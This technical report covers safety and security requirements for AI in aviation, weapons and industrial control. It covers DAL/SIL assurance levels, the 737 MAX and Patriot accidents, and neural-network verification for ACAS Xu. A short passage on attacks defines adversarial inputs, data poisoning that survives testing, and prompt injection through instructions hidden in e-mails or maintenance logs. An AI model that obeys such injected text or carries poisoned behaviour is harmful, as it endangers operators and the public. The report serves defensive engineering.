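# Security and resilience requirements for AI in defence, aerospace and industrial control systems

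## What failure-sensitive sectors demand of AI, and why

The systems that run aircraft, weapons, chemical plants, waterworks, power grids and hospital equipment must not fail, because a failure can cause injury, death, large economic losses or major outages. Sai and Buyya (2025) call such systems mission-critical in *Quantum Artificial Intelligence for Mission-Critical Systems*. For decades these systems ran on conventional software, in which programmers wrote out the rules. Operators are now adding machine-learning components, which use rules (the "model") that a computer derives from examples. These components can recognise vehicles in camera images, predict when a pump will wear out, or answer an operator's questions in plain language.

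Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. This works reasonably well for film recommendations, where errors do little harm, but poorly for a flight computer, because an average doesn't show which cases go wrong or how serious the consequences are. Regulators and operators in these sectors therefore also want evidence that the component works reliably under faults and attack, explanations that people can act on, and a safe way to continue operating without it. How much of this they want depends on how serious a failure would be.

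### Harm, time and the option of stopping

Failure sensitivity is how much harm follows when a function fails, and how little time there is to correct it. The same kind of model might forecast maintenance or move an aircraft's tail surfaces. A wrong forecast leaves a technician a week to notice, while a wrong command to the tail may leave a pilot seconds. It also matters whether people can simply switch the thing off. Very roughly, the sectors compare like this:

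| Sector | Worst harm | Time to react | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial plant | Explosion, toxic release, contaminated water | Seconds to hours | Often, at the price of lost production |
| Aircraft | Death of everyone aboard | Seconds near the ground, longer in cruise | Not in flight |
| Weapon system | Death of civilians or friendly troops, or an enemy attack that gets through | Seconds in missile defence, hours in planning | It may spare bystanders, but the mission may fail |
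| Hospital | Death or injury, usually of one patient at a time | Seconds for a ventilator, hours for many diagnoses | For a diagnostic aid, usually; for life support, no |

The last column determines the design. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a harmless state, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault because it has no harmless stopped state. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the main industrial standard for safety systems, gives a simple example of a protective function: when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within two seconds, even if this interrupts production. An aircraft at cruising height has no comparable way to stop safely. Power grids fall between the two, since disconnecting a line protects the equipment, but enough disconnections cause a blackout, which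 is the harm the operators wanted to avoid.

Aviation engineers use "fail-safe" in a broader sense. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for makers of large aircraft, designers must assume that any single component will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. The FAA lists eleven techniques for this, including backup systems that keep the function going, and warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate. Much "fail-safe" aircraft equipment is therefore fail-operational in the narrower sense.

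The same distinction applies to an AI component. If a model that advises plant operators starts to produce nonsense, they can disconnect it and the shutdown system still protects them. If a model flying an aircraft fails, a backup must take over in time, and it must not have failed for the same reason.

### How severity becomes a requirement

Aviation explicitly matches the effort spent on safety to the harm a failure could cause. Designers list each failure condition (a loss or malfunction and its effect on the aircraft and the people in it) and place it in one of five severity categories, which determines how often it may occur. They then assign software a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst failure condition it could cause.

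| Failure category | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, order of magnitude | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
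| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours. The FAA has kept the number but insists that it is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it on paper is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

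A DAL sets how rigorously a developer must build and check the software. Nobody runs Level A software for a billion hours to measure its failure rate. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) counts 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D in DO-178B, the guideline then in use and since replaced by DO-178C. The objectives cover things such as plans, reviews, tests, and a documented trail from each requirement to the code and its tests. People independent of the development team must carry out some of this work.

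Each failure condition has a tolerable rate, but the objectives all concern correctness, and Rushby points out that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. He favours the explanation, which he traces to the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood and others, that the extra work makes the software more likely to be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. One can then estimate a chance of failure from the chance of imperfection. Writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Rushby could report that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, and he gave part of the credit to the industry's conservatism and safety culture.

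Military aviation borrows the same scheme. DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority, sets the level according to the worst credible failure condition.

Industrial plants use the safety integrity level, or SIL, which runs from 1 to 4 with 4 the strictest. A SIL belongs to a safety function, such as opening the valve on the pressure vessel, and unlike a DAL it comes with a target failure rate. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* gives the bands:

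| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of failure per hour | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The chance of failing when needed is a suitable measure for a function that rarely acts, such as an emergency shutdown, while the hourly failure rate suits one in constant use. In the IEC's worked example, an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years but does not make the accident less severe.

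Such figures are easiest to defend for parts that wear out. The IEC separates these random hardware failures from systematic ones, which include wrong specifications, software errors and maintenance mistakes. It says the SIL concept exists because of systematic failures. It cites a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification and another 15% in design and implementation. This finding is a concern for machine learning, because people train models for tasks they find hard to specify.

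### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, by testing alone, that a component fails less than once in a billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence the test must last long enough that a component failing at exactly the limit, λ = 10⁻⁹, would have only a 5% chance of getting through clean:

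e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Even a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years without a single failure. The software also could not be updated in that time, because strictly the count restarts with every change to the program, and retraining a model changes the program.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly show that such software is reliable enough. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. For software that just met this target, the expected wait for the first failure was 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they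 found them, track the falling failure rate, and extrapolate it to the target. For one experimental program, the extrapolated curve reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of those would alone take about 340,000 years.

Their calculation also shows that high average accuracy is not nearly enough here. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the target allows fewer than three failures in a million billion inputs. A model with 99.9% accuracy would produce 36 wrong outputs an hour. Many of those would do no harm, because the next output corrects them or other equipment catches them. Still, the model's error rate is eleven orders of magnitude above the target, and better training will not close that gap.

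The argument applies only to systems that run constantly and must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, and a test time of a tenth of a second per input, could reach their target in 1.3 years, although they doubt that real-time systems ever look like this. At the bottom of the SIL scale, about 300 realistic trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a shutdown function works at least 99 times in 100. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. He concedes that quantification will not always be practical. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing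 Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". These positions are compatible, because test statistics can support an advisory tool or a low-SIL function but fall far short of what the catastrophic category requires.

These sectors ask for design evidence as well as tests. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems but recognises that it may be impossible for complex ones, because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. For those systems it accepts development assurance instead, which is planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would be worse.

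Development assurance relies on tracing requirements through to code. This tracing fails for a trained model because its behaviour depends on numerical weights that no programmer wrote. Slides from NASA list the problems that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took up in its first guidelines on machine learning: the models' behaviour is hard to predict and explain, and developers cannot guarantee robustness or the absence of "unintended function", meaning behaviour that nobody asked for.

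### Accidents and attacks

Everything so far concerns safety, which is protection against accidental failures such as a worn part, a programming mistake or a tired operator. Security is protection against deliberate attack. Accidents and attacks can have similar consequences, but the calculations used for one do not carry over to the other. The FAA's safety analysis includes lightning, gusts and bird strikes as external events but excludes sabotage by definition; aviation has separate industry documents for security.

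The separation is justified because a model's failure rate on ordinary inputs, even if correct, does not predict how often it will fail under attack. A model that fails on one ordinary input in a billion would fail about once every three years at ten inputs a second. An attacker who discovers the bad input can present it during a landing today and again tomorrow.

Probability estimates for catastrophic conditions also normally assume that the several failures they combine have no common cause, but an attacker can deliberately make the main system and its backup fail together. So a security engineer asks what an attacker could reach, what the attacker knows and what damage would follow, and mostly doesn't estimate how often attacks will happen.

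Machine learning gives attackers new ways to attack a system. One is the adversarial input, which an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong result, for instance an image with changes too slight for a person to notice. Sai and Buyya regard such inputs as a threat to the integrity of autonomous systems and the monitors that oversee them.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts data before a model learns from it or retrieves it. The model may then pass its ordinary tests but still misbehave in the cases the attacker targeted.

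Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the programs behind chat assistants. These models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text, so an attacker can get the model to follow an instruction hidden in, say, an e-mail or a maintenance log.

Distribution shift, which can occur without an attacker, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as readings from a replacement sensor or from a winter colder than any on record. Sai and Buyya warn that models can be overconfident on such unfamiliar inputs.

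### Robustness, resilience and explainability

Robustness means performing as required when inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by an attacker. Resilience means the whole system can keep or recover its essential function after a part fails or an attacker compromises it. A hospital whose doctors are used to working without its diagnostic model can be resilient even if the model is fragile. Without a fallback, a server failure would disrupt diagnosis however good the model is.

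Considering the whole system matters because nearly everything in these sectors combines several models, conventional programs, sensors, data sources and people, and safety depends on how they interact. For example, a sound model can receive readings from a broken sensor, or a correct warning can reach an operator who already has forty others on the screen.

Explainability is the ability to give people understandable, relevant and timely information about how a system produced a result. People often forget that the information must be timely. A ten-page account may be what an accident investigator wants, but a pilot with ten seconds to act cannot use it.

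Regulators want robustness and explainability first of all because they have to decide whether to certify a system. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, the framework covers technical robustness, explainability and human oversight. It would classify AI systems by how much authority they have and also, much as for conventional systems, by their safety impact. An approval applies to stated operating conditions, so the applicant has to show that the system behaves acceptably throughout them, including at the edges where training examples were scarce. An inspector who cannot find out why a model produces its outputs has to rely on test results, which have the limits described above.

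The second reason is the need to diagnose failures. Rushby attributes part of aviation's safety record to the industry's practice of investigating every accident and incident and using the lessons in later standards. That works only if investigators can find causes. If they can establish only that the model produced a wrong number, they do not know whether to replace the sensor, the training data or the procedure, and the rest of the fleet keeps flying with the same fault.

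The FAA lets designers rely on the crew to deal with a failure only if they verify that the system indicates the failure, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. Designers cannot use a favourable numerical estimate of crew error to make up for a weakness in any of these, because the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible. If the crew cannot do what the design expects of them, the FAA's guidance is to change the task or the system. A person expected to overrule an AI model is in much the same position as the crew. They need some sign that a particular output is wrong while there is still time to act differently.

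## Accidents with automation before machine learning: Boeing 737 MAX and Patriot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after a flight-control function kept pushing their noses down, and 346 people died. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both designs relied on people to correct the automation, but those people had too little information or time to do it. Neither system used machine learning, and investigators could afterwards read the rules that engineers had written for each.

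### MCAS and the single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some situations they made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down again by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Indonesia's investigators, KNKT, gave the official account of the first crash in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Its conclusions, as reproduced by AirInsight, state that MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, the flaps up and the angle of attack high.

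The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. In both crashes that sensor failed and gave a falsely high reading, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), and MCAS pushed the nose down as designed. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) lists two safety issues, the reliance on a single sensor and MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its command. As long as the sensor read high, the pilots could correct the movement and face it again moments later. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019).

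On the 737 MAX, one broken sensor could cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. Boeing's analysis rated unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS as "Major" in the normal range of flight, two steps below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic therefore did not prevent the design from being approved.

The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in flight conditions. Boeing was following FAA guidance, AirlineRatings reports from the Indonesian findings, but the Lion Air crew took longer. During development Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Because the hazard was rated only Major, Boeing did not have to test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or look at repeated false activations, and it did neither. Those tests might well have shown that pilots would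 struggle, contrary to the assumption behind the rating.

The crews also had little chance of working out what was wrong. AirInsight notes that MCAS was not in their manuals, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected an MCAS indicator light. KNKT concluded that the Lion Air crew did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it. It also found that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and did not fit a rating of Major.

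The House committee says the single-sensor design broke an FAA requirement, which seems to conflict with the idea that the rating permitted it. The most likely explanation is that the design was acceptable for the hazard Boeing had declared, but not for the actual hazard.

The FAA was badly placed to notice the difference. It later set up a panel with NASA and foreign aviation authorities, which reported in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel's main finding, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), was that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and was too little involved in oversight, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody evaluated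 MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

KNKT listed nine contributing factors and did not blame Boeing alone. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) mentions the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida firm that supplied a component.

### The Tornado

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks flying objects by radar and classifies them by computer. In Iraq in 2003 its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The computer classified each object by its flight profile and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic exchange in which a ground station sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies.

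Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met every criterion for a missile, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement and fired, instantly killing the two men in the Tornado.

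The board found eight contributing factors. The computer's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought engineers should have based the criteria on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed at both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado did not respond in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, most likely because of a power fault. Some power failures produced no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know their IFF was not working and had no reason to follow the procedure for that situation. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

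The codes may have been missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a fuller picture of the airspace. The people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions and range.

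The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. Its investigators said the Tornado's failed IFF equipment led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and they found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. But an air-defence system has a wider problem if one failed transponder is enough for it to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

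### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the batteries stayed in this mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience of Patriot and similar systems.

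On 2 April a ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. Hawley says there was no missile and radar interference had produced the track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the target, found no missile there and hit the F/A-18 instead.

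Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and the command centre accepted this. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. The published summary did not explain how the operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. Central Command said that discipline was not warranted, but Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which he thought undeserved.

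If Central Command is right, the operators relied too much on agreement between the two batteries. Batteries with the same type of radar and similar software can make the same mistake for the same reason, so a report from a second battery is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Hawley traces the trouble to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control, so crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it too much. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 working paper. A member of the later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything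 that happened to Patriot in 2003.

Patriot's record shows why trust in the system seemed reasonable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, at least eight of them successfully. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, an excellent average. But those two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. When there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a classifier that is almost always right can still be wrong in a large share of its missile reports.

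### Repairing parts and repairing the combination

Some components failed in these accidents, such as the angle-of-attack sensor and the Tornado's IFF, and the inquiries proposed direct repairs. The RAF commander who reviewed the board's findings asked for a cockpit warning in every IFF failure mode. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had done so.

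The FAA has since required MCAS to read both sensors, according to World of Aviation. Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for a function that can safely switch itself off, but a function that has to keep working would need more than two.

Much else went wrong without anything breaking. MCAS, the Patriot computer and the Patriot crew all followed their rules, and the Tornado flew at the published speeds and heights. In an MIT thesis, McCarthy analysed the Tornado accident using Nancy Leveson's STAMP model, which was designed for such cases and is used to analyse the system as a whole.

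Replacing a part does not fix faults of this kind, so they need a different remedy. The RAF commander wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off. The ground crew had found the Tornado's equipment working before the engines started, but that check could not show whether the equipment would respond in flight. The board asked airspace planners and the people running operations to coordinate more closely. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and for systems that share their data about a target. KNKT wrote that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and redundancy.

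The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. This is the hardest recommendation to carry out, and the board said that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that automation is necessary there, but he doubts that people can supervise it reliably, because they are bad at staying alert through long uneventful stretches and slow to take over when something happens. He asks the Army to accept that the system can be wrong, to train crews on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and to test designs with users early enough to change them.

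After Patriot mistakenly shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force imposed a stricter rule that barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk of another mistaken launch, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew could get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so it is not known whether the rule would have stopped crews from intercepting one in time.

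The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script. Navies have the same difficulty. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports the Navy investigation's finding that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed.

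### What carries over to trained models

Most of this applies to a trained model with little change. A model that reads one faulty sensor can be as wrong as MCAS was, however well it was trained. If the model's hazard rating depends on a person stepping in, someone has to test whether that person can handle the worst and most persistent errors the model can produce, and test again whenever the model gets more authority. Hawley makes the same argument about newer automation, including self-driving cars.

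The history of Patriot's automatic mode is also relevant to machine learning. The Army used logic designed for one environment in another, and the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles suited the range of missiles found worldwide better than Iraq's. With a trained model, this would be distribution shift, and it would be harder to notice because nobody writes down a model's criteria in a form that a planner could compare with local conditions.

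Hawley's complaint that Patriot's rules are brittle may apply less to trained models. He says the rules treat every situation as black or white and leave the grey ones to the operators. A trained model can output a confidence score, which might help a crew decide when to check its output. This helps only if the score is low when the model is wrong, which is often not the case on unfamiliar inputs.

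Machine learning differs most from these earlier systems in what investigators can do after an accident. The RAF board could examine the Patriot's classification criteria, see that a descending Tornado met them and recommend tightening them. With a trained model, investigators could replay the recorded radar data and get the same wrong answer, but they would find no criterion to tighten. The usual repair is to retrain the model with more examples, which can also change its behaviour in other situations.

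Written rules don't guarantee that an accident can be explained, though. The Defense Science Board said the data were often insufficient to establish exactly why the Patriot incidents happened. The rules were also just as readable before the accidents, so the FAA could have studied how MCAS worked before it approved the aircraft.

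## Aircraft collision avoidance by neural network: what can be proved

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises a turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. Its designers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table, which researchers later compressed into 45 small neural networks. Nobody can read these networks as rules, but they are small enough for computers to prove statements about them that hold for every input in a stated range. They have been a standard test case for such proofs since 2017, though a proof about a network can fall well short of proving that aircraft won't collide.

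### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory. The system outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

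The designers built the table by scoring each advisory in each situation on a grid, taking into account how the encounter might develop. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the full table at hundreds of gigabytes. A version with fewer situations still held 120 million of them and needed over 2 GB. Certifying new flight computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted something that would run on existing ones, and they thought 120 MB would be small enough.

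A single network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size, but was 50 times slower than looking up the answer. The developers therefore divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one network runs in any given situation, which brought the speed back to that of the table. The networks that verification researchers use have six layers of 50 units, or about 13,000 parameters each.

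Training again showed that average accuracy is a poor guide. When Julian and colleagues trained the large network to get the scores right on average, it matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best two scores are often close together and a small error can swap them. When they put a heavier penalty on errors that would change the ranking, the figure rose to 90–94%. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of small networks did about as well as the table, with a near-collision probability of 1.45 in 10,000 against 1.47 for the table.

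The networks remain a prototype. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the system in operation uses certified tables. They compared five of the networks with the tables and found agreement on 92–99% of situations that need no turn, but on only 57–70% of those that do, where a mistake matters most. Their tables are larger than the one Julian and colleagues describe, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference in tables rather than from the compression.

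### Proving something about every input

A test checks one input at a time, so a network could still give wrong outputs for the untested inputs in between. Formal verification checks whether a statement, called a property, holds for every input in a region. One ACAS Xu property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with the aircraft moving at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

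A property can also cover the neighbourhood of a single input. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, advisory(x′) = advisory(x).

The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any one input. The formula therefore requires the advisory to stay the same when any or all of the inputs change by at most δ each. Feet and radians are not comparable, so δ is useful only if the inputs are first rescaled to a common range, as Julian and colleagues did before training.

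Such statements are hard to prove because of how the network's units work. Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the unit is active) and turns a negative one into zero (the unit is inactive). If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear formulas, which are easy to check. But a unit may be active for some inputs in a region and inactive for others.

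A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Let the input x lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and let

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 2x − 2)
y = a − b.

Suppose the output y must stay below 1.1. Testing x = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gives y = 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which looks safe but doesn't settle the matter. To prove it, note first that x is never negative, so unit a is always active and a = x. Unit b changes state at x = 1, which leaves two cases:

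- If x ≤ 1, unit b is inactive and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, unit b is active and y = x − (2x − 2) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds for every input between 0 and 2. If the limit had been 0.9, the same calculation would have produced a counterexample that the four tests missed, such as x = 0.95.

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, tries to avoid most of the cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. During the search,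 it temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent and corrects them later.

In the small example, Reluplex would look for an x with y of at least 1.1. In simplified form, the search starts with everything at 0, where y is too small, and raises a to 1.1. Now a no longer matches x, so x must become 1.1 too. But then b must be 0.2, which lowers y to 0.9. Raising x further doesn't help, because b grows twice as fast as a. In the published version, after five repairs to the same unit, the algorithm stops repairing it and splits the problem into the two cases above. Neither case contains a solution, so no input violates the property, and the property is proved.

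Reluplex also narrows the possible range of each unit as it runs, which is how the hand calculation settled unit a. In Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### The properties tested in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all of the 45 networks and others on just one. The time for each property is the total across the networks tested.

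| | Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same kind of intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
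| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False | 11 hours |
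| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Distant intruder after "strong left": clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex was a considerable advance over general-purpose solvers. On eight easier problems, with a limit of four hours each, the best of those solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

Katz and colleagues judged the failure of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. That judgement may well be reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result, about a property that had seemed desirable when it was written. Checking property 8 exposed a real error, a disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown this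 discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues checked local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. They proved that the advisory stays the same around one input for δ = 0.1, which took about four hours. Around another, they found inputs that changed the advisory at δ = 0.05, though none existed at 0.025. These results apply only around the inputs tested. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which covers all inputs at once, but could prove it only for small networks.

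Boniol and colleagues have since checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. Four of them (1, 2, 5 and 7) fail for at least some previous advisories, and they ask whether the tables or the properties should count as correct. These results conflict less with the 2017 proofs than they seem to. Properties 5 and 7 fail only in tables for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not tested. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which Boniol and colleagues left out of their version of the tables, so they presumably checked something slightly different. Their question is still a good one, because the value of a proof depends on whether people chose the right property to prove.

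### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verification tools compare them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven teams and 3,618 questions in 30 groups. ACAS Xu is still one of the groups, with 186 questions. Some of these originally ran for days, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

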